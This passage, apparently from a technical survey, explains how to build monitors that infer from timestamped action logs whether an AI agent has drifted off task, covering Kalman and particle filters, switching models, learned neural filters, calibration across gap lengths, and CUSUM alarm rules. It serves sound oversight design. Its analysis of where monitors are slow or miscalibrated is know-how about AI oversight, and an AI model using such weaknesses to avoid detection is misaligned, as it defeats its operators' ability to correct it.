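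In this example, X reverts to its typical level of 0 at a rate of 0.5 per hour and has a stationary variance of 1. Readings of X have a measurement variance of 0.25. A thorough check has just established that X is exactly 0, so the starting variance is zero. The next reading is 2.

| Gap before the reading | Predicted variance | Gain | Estimate after the reading | Standard deviation after the reading |
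|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 1 hour | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1.43 | 0.42 |
| 6 hours | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.45 |

Five minutes after the check, X has had little time to move, so the filter treats most of the difference between the new reading and its estimate as noise. After six hours, the check hardly affects the estimate, which mostly follows the new reading. If readings then came every five minutes, the gain would settle at 0.41.

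The variances in the table would be the same if the reading had been 0 or 20, because the formulas for P̃, K and P don't contain y. A Kalman filter is therefore as certain after a surprising reading as after an expected one. A designer can check for surprises separately by comparing each reading with its predicted distribution, which has variance P̃ + R. The reading of 2 is 3.5 standard deviations from its prediction after five minutes but only 1.8 after six hours. Repeated deviations as large as the first mean that the model is wrong or that something has happened to the agent.

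*Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) compares two otherwise identical versions of a model that learns its dynamics from data. One used the true time gap for each transition, and the other always used the average gap. They performed almost equally well when the true gap was average. The version that used the true gap stayed close to ideal calibration at one gap shorter and one longer than any in its training data.

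The gap formulas above are exact only because the pull towards μ is proportional to the distance from it. For other dynamics, *Nonlocal Bayesian Modeling of Continuous Spatio-Temporal Dynamics* (2026) solves the equation for the mean numerically and adds a variance of σ²Δ. The paper calls this a simplifying choice, and it works best for short gaps. In the example above, it would give a variance of 0.083 after five minutes, close to the true value of 0.080. After six hours, it would give 6, while the true value is 1.

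### Do agents drift like this?

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an agent a drift score from 0 to 1. By default, 60% of the score comes from broken rules and 40% from the difference between the agent's recent mix of actions and a reference mix. The paper assumes that the score follows the equation dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW, where α is the natural drift rate and γ is the rate at which enforcement pulls the agent back. It proves that the score then settles into a Gaussian distribution with mean α/γ and variance σ²/(2γ), but this isn't evidence that real scores follow the equation. The paper's design rule, that γ should exceed α so that expected drift stays below 1, is also weak, because the score can't exceed 1 by definition. The paper describes the Gaussian's share below zero as negligible, but that share would be 16% if the mean and standard deviation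 were both 0.1.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured drift in language models as the divergence between a model's word predictions and those of GPT-4.1. In one task, models rewrote a passage for eight turns while new instructions increasingly conflicted with the original ones. They regressed the change in divergence from one turn to the next on its current level. The slopes were all negative, and they concluded that a restoring force keeps drift bounded.

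The slopes don't support a restoring force, though. A slope of b means that each deviation from the typical level is on average 1 + b times the previous one. In an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, this factor is between 0 and 1. A slope of −1 makes it zero, which is also what we would see if each turn's divergence were independent noise. Five of the six slopes that Dongre and colleagues report lie between −0.96 and −1.43. The sixth is −2.44, which taken literally means that deviations change sign every turn and grow. The study does show that divergence didn't climb steadily over eight turns.

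Measurement noise could also produce slopes near −1 by hiding real persistence. When readings are equally spaced, a designer can regress each value on the previous one and compute the reversion rate as −ln(slope)/Δ, as the mains-frequency study does. Noise in the readings makes this slope too small, and so the rate too high. In the worked example, hourly readings would give a reversion rate of 0.72 per hour instead of 0.5. Readings every five minutes would give 3.2, because X barely moves between readings and most of the variation is noise. It is safer to choose θ, σ and R together by maximising the likelihood that the filter assigns to the whole log, which also works with uneven gaps.

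*BaRe-Mem* (2026) uses a Kalman-type update to estimate how reliable each of six small language models is as an adviser, and revises the estimate whenever an answer has been checked. When the advisers received more misleading information, their accuracy fell and so did the estimates, but the estimates didn't match the actual probability of a correct answer. A monitor that used them would detect the direction of a change in reliability but could misjudge how reliable an adviser was.

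### Why counts and categories don't fit

An action log consists mostly of events and labels rather than numerical readings. Suppose X is now the agent's level of activity on a logarithmic scale, so that the agent logs an average of e^X actions every five minutes. At the typical level, X = 0, the average is one action every five minutes, or 12 per hour. Mews and colleagues use the same link between a hidden level and a count. In this model, the number of actions has a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the noise depends on the hidden state. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that the exact belief is then no longer Gaussian, and every Kalman-style rule is an approximation.

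To see how large the error can be, we start with a belief about X that has mean 0 and variance 1, and we treat X as constant during the five minutes. A simple Kalman filter approximates the expected count as 1 + X and the noise variance as 1.

| Actions in five minutes | Exact mean | Exact variance | Kalman mean | Kalman variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.68 | 0.62 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 0.22 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

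Five actions are strong evidence of high activity, because a slow agent would almost never produce that many. Observing no actions rules out a high level of activity but barely distinguishes a low level from a very low one. The Kalman filter gives both observations the same weight, and after five actions it overestimates the expected rate by more than a factor of two.

Categories fit even worse, because tool names have no order and so can't be modeled as X plus noise. A designer could code flagged actions as 1 and unflagged ones as 0, but the filter would then predict values below 0 and above 1, and it would reduce its variance as much after a routine unflagged action as after a rare flag. Grouping actions helps, since the share of flags among 500 actions is close to Gaussian. But an agent that takes 12 actions an hour needs almost 42 hours to produce 500, and X would change a great deal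 in that time.

### Grids

When the hidden state is a single number, X, the designer can use the forward recursion again. Mews and colleagues divide the range of X into m narrow cells and treat each cell as a state of a hidden Markov model. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck formulas give the transition probabilities for a time gap of any length, and the emission model can use any distribution, including those for counts and categories.

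The method was tested on 2,000 simulated counts with a true reversion rate of 0.5. The estimated rate was 0.19 with twenty cells, 0.494 with fifty, and 0.495 with a hundred or more. Fitting a model with at least a hundred cells took about a minute on an ordinary processor. Slowly changing states needed more cells.

That last finding matters for agent logs because many of their gaps are shorter than a second. With a reversion rate of 0.5 per hour and a stationary variance of 1, X typically moves by 0.009 in 0.3 seconds. If the range from −3 to 3 is divided into a hundred cells, each is 0.06 wide. Starting from the middle of a cell, X has about a one in a thousand chance of leaving it, so the grid underestimates how much X moves during a burst. The designer can use more cells or merge the burst into one observation. Adding a second hidden number is a bigger obstacle, because a hundred cells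 for each number gives 10,000 states and 100 million transition probabilities for every gap.

### Particle filters

Another option is a particle filter, the method of weighted guesses that Zhu, Katt and Kaski used on their maze agents. Here each guess, or particle, is a possible value of X. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) sets out the simplest version, the bootstrap filter, for monitoring. For an action log it works like this:

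1. Draw perhaps 1,000 particles from the initial belief and give them equal weights.
2. When an observation arrives, simulate each particle's path across the gap. For an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, one random draw gives the exact distribution at the end. For other dynamics, the program takes many small steps, adding a bit of drift and a bit of noise each time.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation given that particle, then rescale the weights to add up to one. If the count is zero in the example above, the factor is 0.69 for a particle at −1, 0.37 for one at 0 and 0.07 for one at 1.
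4. Resample by drawing 1,000 new particles from the old ones, with probabilities equal to their weights. Heavy particles get several copies and light ones tend to disappear. All weights are then equal again.

The probability that X is in an acceptable range is the total weight of the particles in that range. If a gap with no actions counts as evidence, step 3 must also use the whole simulated path, because the probability of no action depends on the action rate throughout the gap.

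The computation grows in proportion to the number of particles, but the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number. With 1,000 equally weighted particles, an estimated probability of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The estimate for an outcome with a probability of 0.1% depends on about one particle.

Without resampling, a few particles would soon carry almost all the weight. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) measures this with the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, a count of zero reduces the effective size of 1,000 particles to 670, and a count of five reduces it to 255. Each additional hidden number with its own observations shrinks the effective sample size by a further factor. With five such numbers and a count of five for each, it would be about one. Particle filters therefore scale poorly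 with the dimension of the state, as *Neural Bayesian Filtering* (2025) notes.

Resampling can also fail, because it creates identical copies of particles that only the noise in the dynamics separates again. During a burst, when the gaps last seconds, the copies hardly move apart. After several rounds, most particles may descend from a few ancestors, and the filter concentrates its probability on a narrow range of values. If the true value lies outside that range, the filter has no particles near it to give more weight. For a state that never changes, such as a fixed goal, the copies don't separate at all.

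Resampling only when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles slows the loss of distinct particles. Moving each particle slightly after resampling, in a way that leaves the belief unchanged, also helps. During long gaps between log entries, particles spread out widely, and a very informative observation may then match almost none of them. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring* recommends more elaborate variants in that case, such as auxiliary particle filters, which use the new observation to help choose which particles to carry forward.

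### When a mode governs the drift

An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process always predicts a return to normal, which is the wrong forecast if the agent has started doing something else. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) reports a possible case from a company's own agents. Over 15 days, a Kalman filter tended to predict that a health score would hold steady or rise over the next eight hours, but the score fell in 76.8% of cases. A simpler exponential method predicted the direction correctly 76.8% of the time, the same rate as always predicting a fall. The data include only two episodes of degradation, too few to show which method gives better warnings.

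A switching model combines a discrete mode with a graded state. The mode changes according to a generator, as before, and sets the graded state's typical level, reversion rate or fluctuation strength. In *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*, for instance, the modes share one drift and differ in their fluctuations.

Suppose an unusualness score reverts towards 0 when the agent is on task and towards 3 when it is off task, with the other numbers from the Kalman example. The score starts at 0 and the next reading is 2. If the gap between them is an hour, an agent that went off task at the start of the gap is 6.6 times as likely to produce that reading as one that stayed on task. If the gap is five minutes, it is only twice as likely, because the score has had little time to move towards its new level. A mode that affects only the level the score reverts to therefore takes time to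 detect, however often the monitor takes readings.

A Kalman filter would give the exact belief about the score if the whole history of modes were known. But the history is hidden, and even if the agent can switch modes only at observations, the number of possible histories doubles with every observation, to more than a million after 20. One common approximation merges the histories that end in the same mode and keeps a single Gaussian for each mode.

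A Rao-Blackwellised particle filter instead samples histories of only the discrete part, and a Kalman filter inside each particle tracks the graded part. *Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025) uses this to infer where a moving agent is heading from noisy observations of its position. Each particle represents a possible intention, weighted by how well the observed positions match it. Sampling only intentions takes less computation than sampling both intentions and positions, so the method makes sense wherever the graded part is close to linear and Gaussian.

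### The general equations

Around 1960, Ruslan Stratonovich and Harold Kushner worked out how a belief about a graded state changes when noisy measurements arrive continuously. In the Kushner–Stratonovich equation, the probability density over X moves and spreads according to the dynamics, and the measurements reweight it. A value of X gains probability if the prediction from it matched the latest measurement better than the current average prediction did, and loses probability otherwise. The equation is nonlinear because the average prediction depends on the density itself. Moshe Zakai's equation is linear, and so easier to work with, because it leaves out the rescaling that keeps the total probability at one. Dividing by the total at the end gives the same belief.

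Both are equations for a whole curve, so solving them exactly usually means tracking infinitely many numbers. Tracking only a few summaries, such as the mean and variance, is generally not enough, because the change in the mean depends on the variance, the change in the variance depends on the skewness, and so on without end. The main exceptions are linear Gaussian models, which only require tracking the mean and variance, and models with finitely many states, which only require tracking one probability per state.

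Action logs have the same difficulty. While an agent with action rate λ(X) is silent, the mean of the belief changes at the rate

dm/dt = θ(μ − m) − Cov(X, λ(X)).

With two states, the covariance is a simple function of the belief, and it produced the last term in the earlier equation for silence. If λ(X) is 12e^X, the covariance depends on the entire shape of the density. Grids, particles and Gaussians each approximate that shape with finitely many numbers.

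### Graded state or a few modes?

Mews and colleagues observe that whether to treat a hidden state as graded or as a set of categories is often a modelling choice. Financial analysts usually treat the nervousness of a market as a graded quantity, but some divide it into calm and nervous. Reliability can also be modelled either way. *BaRe-Mem* tracks it by degree, while *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses a filter with two states and reports the probability of one of them as its reliability score. That score also varies by degree, but it measures how likely the agent is to be in that state. A 50% probability that an agent is off task means that it is equally likely to be on or off task, whereas a midpoint on a graded scale means that it is behaving moderately oddly.

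It can be surprisingly hard to tell from data whether a hidden state varies by degree or switches between a few levels. In the two-state example, the correlation between states Δ hours apart is e^(−0.5Δ), exactly as for an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with a reversion rate of 0.5. The models differ in whether values cluster around two levels or one, but noisy readings blur that difference. Mews and colleagues fitted a graded state to surveys of offending among 1,093 young people and found that it described the data far better than a model with no hidden state. This is good evidence of persistence, but a model with two or three discrete states might have captured that persistence equally well.

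Tracking a single hidden number takes little computing time. Dividing its range into a hundred cells requires 10,000 multiplications per observation, compared with four for two modes, but a computer does them in a tiny fraction of a second. The dynamics also have few parameters to estimate, since an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process has three while three freely switching modes have six rates. The emission model is harder to specify because the designer has to know how the probability of each kind of action changes along the whole scale. Reviewers will also struggle to agree that an agent was at 0.7, even if they can agree that it was off task.

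A model with two or three modes is therefore the better starting point for most action logs, especially when the response is also discrete, such as pausing the agent. A graded state is more useful if the monitor often receives numerical scores and operators want to act on a trend, for instance by scheduling a review before reliability falls below 90%. A designer with both kinds of model can compare the probabilities they give to new logs and keep the graded one only if it predicts better.

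## Filters learned from data

The filters described so far need a designer to write down how the hidden state changes and how it affects the agent's actions. A designer with thousands of logs but no good guess at the equations can train a neural network on the logs instead. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) surveys this work. Much of it builds on the neural ordinary differential equation, introduced in 2018, in which a network computes the rate of change of a hidden vector. The vector has perhaps a hundred numbers with no assigned meaning. A small output network turns it into a prediction, such as the probability that the agent is off task.

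### A differential equation between observations

The simplest learned filter is ODE-RNN, from 2019. Gou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PCD*, write it in two steps:

across the gap: h̃ = the solution of dh/dt = f(h) at the end of the gap, starting from the last vector h

at the observation x: h = GRU(h̃, x)

Here f is a neural network, and a program solves the equation numerically. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a network that proposes a new vector and blends it with the old one. For each entry, a learned weight between 0 and 1 determines how much of the old value remains. GRU-ODE-Bayes, also from 2019, builds f itself from a continuous version of the GRU.

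The filter that counts silence as evidence already has this form. Its vector is a single number, the belief p, its f is the equation for silence, and Bayes' rule takes the place of the GRU. A large enough ODE-RNN could therefore learn the exact filter for the two-state example, including what silence implies, without being given any rates. But nothing in its design constrains the vector over long gaps. The two-state filter always returns to a fixed level during a long silence, while a network f fitted to gaps of a few seconds could move the vector to any value over 13.9 hours.

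Neural jump ODEs have the same structure and come with a theorem. As Crowell, Krach and Teichmann (2025) explain in *Neural Jump ODEs as Generative Models*, their predictions converge to the conditional expectation of the process given the observations so far, even if those are irregular and incomplete. For a process that equals 1 when the agent is off task and 0 otherwise, the conditional expectation is the belief. (The paper itself treats only continuous paths, but notes that the framework allows jumps.)

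The theorem describes a limit, so a designer can't use it to work out how many logs are needed. It also assumes that the process is independent, or at least conditionally independent, of the observation times, which isn't true of the two-state example. To train on this target, the designer also needs runs in which someone has labelled the agent's state.

### Latent SDEs with a learned posterior

Between observations, an ODE-RNN's vector follows a single path. A latent stochastic differential equation (SDE) treats the hidden state as random instead. It has a learned drift f_p, which describes how the state tends to move in general, and noise of strength σ. A second network, the learned posterior, takes in the observations and gives a different drift f_q, which steers the state along paths that fit this particular log. Smith, Trippe and Linderman (2026), in *Closing the Approximation Gap in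 Simulation-free Latent SDEs*, set out the usual training objective. For a state x with a single dimension and observations yᵢ at times tᵢ, it is to minimise

−Σ E[log p(yᵢ | x(tᵢ))] + D₀ + ½ ∫ E[(f_q − f_p)²]/σ² dt,

where D₀ measures how far the posterior's starting distribution is from the general one. The first term is small when the paths explain the observations. The integral is the cost of steering, and without it the posterior could bend to fit every stray entry.

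Older methods estimate the integral by simulating paths in small time steps, which is slow for long records. Simulation-free methods, such as SDE Matching from 2025, specify the distribution of the state at each moment and derive a drift that produces it, so they can train on randomly chosen moments. But many drifts produce the same distribution at every moment, and these methods fix one in advance.

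The two agents that cycle through searching, editing and executing in opposite directions each end up with a one-third chance of being in any phase, so distributions at single moments can't distinguish them. Smith and colleagues find that an arbitrary choice of drift is most harmful when observations are sparse or noisy. Their method searches for a better drift among those that fit, and they report that it matches simulation in a fraction of the time. The choice of drift matters when a monitor has to estimate whether the agent has been off task for the whole past hour, because this depends on the agent's path and not just on the probability at each moment.

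Most latent SDE methods infer the path from a complete record. Yang (2026), in *Pathwise Learning of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Partial Observations*, instead trains a network that takes the observations up to time t and generates possible paths of the hidden state up to t. The method also learns the dynamics, which a particle filter needs in advance. It worked on simulated systems with sparse observations, but its theory assumes a noisy signal that arrives continuously, so using it on a log of separate events would be an extrapolation.

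### Continuous recurrent units

Continuous recurrent units, introduced in 2022, use an explicit Kalman update instead of learning one. A network encodes each observation as a reading of the hidden vector and a noise variance for that reading. The vector follows a linear stochastic differential equation, so predictions across a gap of any length can be computed with an exact formula, without a numerical solver.

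A continuous recurrent unit can learn to give flags a low noise variance and routine actions a high one, which removes one weakness of the ordinary Kalman filter on action logs. Its distribution over the vector is still a bell curve, though, and the width of that curve doesn't measure the uncertainty about whether the agent is off task, so the designer has to check the output probability separately.

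### Elapsed time as an input

The simplest option is to give an ordinary sequence model the length of each gap as an extra input. *Still Competitive* (2025) calls the GRU version GRU-Δt and uses it as a baseline for its own recurrent model, alongside ODE-RNN and several newer designs. GRU-D (2018) also makes its hidden vector decay over the gap. Since the gaps in agent logs range from under a second to many hours, the logarithm of the gap is probably a better input than the raw length.

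A model of this kind runs only when a new log entry arrives, so the monitor's output stays the same however long the agent goes without logging an action. The designer can fix this by adding a "nothing yet" entry to the log every minute or so, both in training and in use.

Some newer sequence models use continuous-time equations, but their time steps don't necessarily match real time. State-space models multiply the hidden vector by exp(AΔ) at each step, much as the two-state filter multiplies its belief by exp(QΔ). In Mamba, a model of this type, the network computes Δ from the input. Unless the designer supplies the real time between actions, such a model runs in a learned version of sample time.

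### Which models can monitor live

Many of the published models smooth rather than filter, so they can't monitor live as they stand.

| Model | Across a gap | Use of observations | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODE-RNN, GRU-ODE-Bayes, neural jump ODE | Learned differential equation | Learned update at each one | Yes |
| Continuous recurrent unit | Exact linear formula | Kalman update at each one | Yes |
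| GRU with elapsed time | No change until the next entry | Learned update at each one | Yes, with added "nothing yet" entries |
| Yang's latent SDE | Learned drift | Everything up to the present | Yes |
| Latent ODE | Learned differential equation | Encodes the record into a starting state | Only by rerunning it on the log so far |
| SDE Matching | Learned distribution at each moment | Encodes the whole record | Only by rerunning it on the log so far |

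Rerunning a whole-record model after every new entry is legitimate, but each run takes more computation as the log grows. The designer must also train the model on logs cut off at random points. A live monitor needs estimates at the end of the record, and complete logs alone provide few training examples of that case.

Published results can obscure this difference. *SDE-Attention* (Fang, Le Gia and Salim, 2025) adds attention, a learned weighting of features, to a stochastic version of ODE-RNN. The paper tests models on classifying whole series after deleting 30%, 60% or 90% of the values at random. On single-variable datasets, the best variant beats the plain model by an average of about 4, 6 and 10 percentage points, respectively. But that variant computes its weights with a network that reads the series in both directions. This is fine for classifying a finished recording, but some of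 the gain may come from later values that a live monitor wouldn't have.

### What the true gap is worth

*Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* provides the cleanest test of whether a learned model benefits from timestamps, comparing a version that uses the true gaps with one that uses their average. The researchers simulated a five-dimensional Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process and trained on gaps of 0.002 and 0.008 time units, so the version without timestamps assumed 0.005 throughout. They tested both versions on three gaps absent from the training data.

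To measure calibration, they divide each prediction error by the standard deviation the model predicted, square the result and average the squares. A value of 1 is ideal. Lower values mean the model is too uncertain, and higher values mean it is overconfident.

| Test gap | Calibration with true gap | Calibration with average gap | Gain in log-likelihood from true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 2.07 |
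| 0.005 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.010 | 1.00 | 2.07 | 0.97 |

A gain of 2.07 means that the version with the true gap assigned the next observation about eight times the probability density. The size of the miscalibration matches a simple calculation. Over short gaps, variance grows in proportion to time, so a model that always assumes a gap of 0.005 predicts five times the correct variance at 0.001 and half the correct variance at 0.010, which would give calibration values of 0.2 and 2.

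Both versions recovered the hidden coordinates with correlations of about 0.997. A model can therefore learn a good representation of the hidden state and still give badly wrong estimates of uncertainty. The test also covers a narrow range of time gaps, with the longest ten times the shortest. In TraceLab, by contrast, a long wait for a human is more than 100,000 times as long as the median tool call.

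Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the use of timestamps in a learned posterior in *Simulation-Free Learning of GP-SDEs from Irregular Observations*. The encoder in SDE Matching ignores the real times and treats observations as evenly spaced. Lin and colleagues give their encoder the length of each gap and weight each observation by how close it is in time to the moment in question. To compare the two encoders, they trained both on 1,024 simulated paths of the Lorenz system, a standard model of chaotic motion. Each path had 41 time points, but the encoders received only nine observations from one randomly placed window.

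The typical error in the learned drift was 0.32 with the true times and 2.83 without them. This large gap comes from a setup that is unusually hard for the old encoder, because the nine observations cover at most 40% of the path and treating them as evenly spaced along it probably stretches and shifts them badly. The method is also a smoother, so its success at reconstructing a path doesn't show how well it would track one live.

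### When a constant forecast wins

A model that handles gaps correctly may still predict no better than a simple one. In *Physiome-ODE*, Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) compared four models from the neural ODE family, including GRU-ODE-Bayes and continuous recurrent units, with a baseline that forecasts a constant. Each model received the first half of a record and forecast the second half. The table gives the mean squared error on intensive-care data (first three rows) and climate data (last row).

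| Dataset | Best ODE-family model | Constant forecast | GraFITi |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet-2012 | 0.411 | 0.407 | 0.401 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.531 | 0.543 | 0.491 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.336 | 0.324 | 0.285 |
| USHCN | 0.662 | 0.875 | 0.636 |

The figures show the constant forecast winning narrowly on two of the four datasets and tying on MIMIC-III, where the best ODE model is ahead by less than the random variation between runs. According to the abstract, the constant forecast wins on all three.

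The baseline is a version of GraFITi, a graph network that reads the patient's whole history, modified so that it doesn't see the forecast time. Its forecasts therefore differ between patients but are the same for every future moment. Its success suggests that these datasets contain little predictable movement over time. Klötergens and colleagues suspect that important causes are missing from the data, since nobody can forecast blood glucose without knowing what the patient ate. An agent log without the user's messages could have the same problem.

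To test ODE models more fairly, they built 50 datasets by simulating published models from biology. They varied the starting values, constants and durations, and chose the settings under which the curves changed most. A member of the neural ODE family performed best overall on this benchmark, although no model won on every dataset. However, differential equations generated all the data, and the datasets include every relevant variable. The benchmark shows that these models can learn continuous dynamics when the data contain them, but a designer still has to find out whether agent logs contain such dynamics.

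Evidence from elsewhere is similarly divided. *Modeling Irregular Astronomical Time Series with Neural Stochastic Delay Differential Equations* (2025) trained models on complete data and tested them on irregular samples. Most recurrent models got much worse, but the paper's own model, in which the rate of change depends on past values as well as the present one, barely did. It also performed best when all the models were trained on irregular data. By contrast, *Still Competitive* argues in its title for recurrent models, and Spaeh and colleagues found that a plain GRU predicted the timing of business events better than a neural Hawkes process.

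A GRU that takes elapsed time as an input is therefore the baseline that an ODE model should have to beat on agent logs. The GRU is quick to train, and if the ODE model can't improve on it, the log probably has no continuous dynamics worth modelling.

### What carries over to agent logs

None of these studies used agent logs. They mostly used measurements such as heart rates and sensor voltages, and usually scored models by squared error. The easiest difference to handle is that the actions in agent logs are categorical. The designer can represent each kind of action as a learned vector at the input, have the network output a probability for each kind, and train it on the log-likelihood. Only continuous recurrent units need more care, because their encoder has to turn a tool name into a reading with Gaussian noise.

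The shortage of labelled failures is much harder to overcome. A GRU with 20 inputs and a hidden state of 100 numbers has about 36,000 parameters, compared with six in the two-state example. Fifty labelled off-task runs might be enough to estimate six parameters, but the GRU could memorise them.

The usual approach is to train the network on a large collection of unlabelled logs to predict the next action and its time, then fit a small classifier that predicts the labels from the hidden vector. This makes good use of public collections such as AgentLogs. But the network learns to keep information that helps predict ordinary work, so if an agent's next action changes only slightly when it goes off task, the hidden vector may barely reflect the change.

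When a developer replaces the language model behind an agent, the agent's action rates, flag rates and switching rates may all change. In the two-state example, the designer can re-estimate these six numbers and see which have changed, but a learned filter spreads them over thousands of weights, so the designer has to retrain the network or at least test it again. Cho and colleagues' failure predictors, which were not continuous-time filters, lost accuracy when they were moved from one language model to another.

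For most agent logs, combining the two approaches looks more sensible than using a fully learned filter. The designer keeps a generator with two or three states, whose behaviour over long gaps is known, and uses a network only for the emission model, because writing probabilities by hand for the text of commands and results is hopeless. A fully learned filter becomes attractive for an organisation that runs one stable agent at large scale and can label many hundreds of its runs.

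### Testing a belief on gaps it was not trained on

A monitor's beliefs are calibrated if the agent is off task in 30% of the cases where the monitor reports a 30% chance of that, and likewise for every other value. Accurate forecasts can still be poorly calibrated. On data from a gas furnace, with 60% of the training outputs removed, Lin and colleagues' forecasts had a typical error of 1.89, against 2.92 for an older method. But their average negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving low probability to what happened, was 17.4, against 2.8 for the older method. A bell curve centred on each forecast, with a standard deviation of 1.89, would have scored about 2.1. Their model was evidently far too confident on this dataset, although it had the best score on two of the other four.

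For a yes-or-no state, let p be the belief and let y be 1 if the agent was off task and 0 if not. The counterpart of the earlier calibration measure is

Σ (y − p)² / Σ p(1 − p).

It averages 1 for a calibrated belief. Suppose a monitor treats every gap as five minutes long. At the start of each gap, it correctly assigns a 2% probability to the agent being off task, and we check the agent's true state at the end of the gap.

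| Gap | Monitor's belief | Agent actually off task | Calibration measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.0 |
| 1 hour | 2.7% | 9.1% | 3.3 |
| 6 hours | 2.7% | 19.1% | 6.8 |

If 98% of the gaps last five minutes and 1% fall into each of the other groups, the pooled measure is 1.08, so the monitor would pass a pooled test while missing most of the danger after a long gap. *Beyond MSE* (2026) studies the same issue in forecasting benchmarks. It trains eleven models in the usual way and changes only how much weight each test time gets in the score. An agent log is an extreme case, because most entries come in bursts while most of the time passes in a few long waits. Calibration results should therefore always be broken down by gap length.

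The designer should hold out whole runs, since entries from the same run resemble each other, and should leave some gap lengths out of the training data. The designer can then create test gaps of any length by deleting stretches of entries from the held-out runs. If the filter uses silence as evidence, the designer should turn off its silence term during these gaps, because the agent was active then. If the agent's state is unlabelled, the designer can compare the predicted probabilities for the next action with the actions that followed. This tests the model's predictions, but not whether its "off task" state corresponds to the agent being off task.

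Long gaps are rare, which limits what such a test can establish. If a group has 100 gaps and the agent is off task after 20% of them, the measured share has a standard error of 4 percentage points, or more if several gaps come from one run. In the TraceLab data, only 1% of human waits exceed 13.9 hours, so finding 100 waits longer than that would require about 10,000 waits.

If the beliefs are too extreme, the designer can multiply their log-odds by a constant below 1, using labelled runs to choose one constant for short gaps and another for long gaps. This leaves the ranking of cases within each group unchanged and needs far fewer labels than retraining. The designer cannot fit a constant for gaps longer than any in the labelled runs, so for those it is safer to let the belief return to the base rate at the speed the generator gives.

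## From belief to alarm

An operator who wants to pause an agent, or send its session to a reviewer, needs a rule for turning the monitor's belief into an alarm. Every such rule trades false alarms against detection delay, the time from a change in the hidden state to the alarm.

### Thresholds on the belief

The simplest rule raises an alarm when the belief reaches a fixed value, which should depend on how much time each of the two possible mistakes wastes. Suppose an unnecessary pause loses 10 minutes of the agent's work, and failing to pause an off-task agent leads to 90 minutes of repairs. If p is the belief that the agent is off task, pausing is worthwhile when 90p > 10(1 − p), or p is above 10%. In the two-state example, 15 minutes of silence after a person's check raises the belief to 18%, which justifies a pause even though the agent is probably still on task.

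A threshold on a calibrated belief also limits the share of false alarms. If the monitor alarms only at 90% or more, at most one alarm in ten is false. But some kinds of evidence cannot raise the belief enough to meet a high threshold. During a long silence the belief levels off at 95%, so silence alone would never trigger an alarm set at 97%.

The cost calculation treats the pause as a one-time decision, but the operator could wait a few minutes for more evidence. The theory of quickest detection allows for this by penalizing every hour of delay. If the agent goes off task once, at a constant rate, and never returns, the best rule is still a fixed threshold on the belief, provided that the designer knows the action rates before and after the change. *Adaptive Poisson disorder problem* (2006) studies the harder case in which the rate of events changes suddenly and the new rate is not known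 in advance. The monitor then has to learn the new rate while deciding whether a change has happened.

### CUSUM

A belief depends on the switching rates, which a designer may not know. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, does without them. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It asks how much better "off task since time s" explains the recent log than "on task throughout", and takes the most favourable starting time s:

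W(t) = the maximum over s ≤ t of log [ P(log from s to t | off task) / P(log from s to t | on task) ].

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

In the two-state example, W is easy to update by hand:

- During silence, it rises by 12 − 4 = 8 nats per hour.
- At a flagged action, it rises by ln(0.8/0.24) = 1.20, because an off-task agent produces 0.8 flagged actions per hour and an on-task agent 0.24.
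- At an unflagged action, it falls by 1.30, because ln(3.2/11.76) = −1.30.
- It never falls below zero.

Suppose h is 8.4 and W starts at zero. Fifteen minutes of silence and a flagged action bring W to 3.2. Another 20 minutes of silence and a second flagged action bring it to 7.1, and ten more minutes of silence push it past h and set off the alarm. An unflagged action during this time would have offset the increase from about ten minutes of silence.

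The floor at zero prevents good behaviour from offsetting later evidence that the agent is off task. Without it, W would fall by an average of 7.0 nats per hour while the agent was on task. If the agent went off task after ten hours of ordinary work, W would take almost 15 hours to return to zero.

### How fast the evidence comes in

The average rate at which W rises while the agent is off task determines the detection delay. To find it, multiply each change in W by how often it happens when the agent is off task, and add the steady rise from silence:

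8 + 0.8 × 1.20 − 3.2 × 1.30 = 4.8 nats per hour.

A monitor that ignores timing gets evidence only from the flags. Each action then contributes ln(0.20/0.02) if it is flagged and ln(0.80/0.98) if it isn't. At four actions per hour, the rate is

4 × (0.2 × 2.30 − 0.8 × 0.20) = 1.2 nats per hour.

So timing provides three quarters of the evidence in this example.

For a CUSUM with an average of T hours between false alarms, the detection delay is, to first order, ln T divided by the evidence rate. With one false alarm per 1,000 hours on task, ln T is 6.9, and the delay is about 1.4 hours with timing and marks, or 5.8 hours with marks alone. An off-task spell in the example lasts 2.5 hours on average, so a monitor that uses only marks would usually raise the alarm after the agent had returned to the task.

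| One false alarm per | Delay, timing and marks | Spells that outlast it | Delay, marks alone | Spells that outlast it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.5 h | 83% | 1.9 h | 46% |
| 100 hours | 1.0 h | 68% | 3.9 h | 21% |
| 1,000 hours | 1.4 h | 56% | 5.8 h | 10% |
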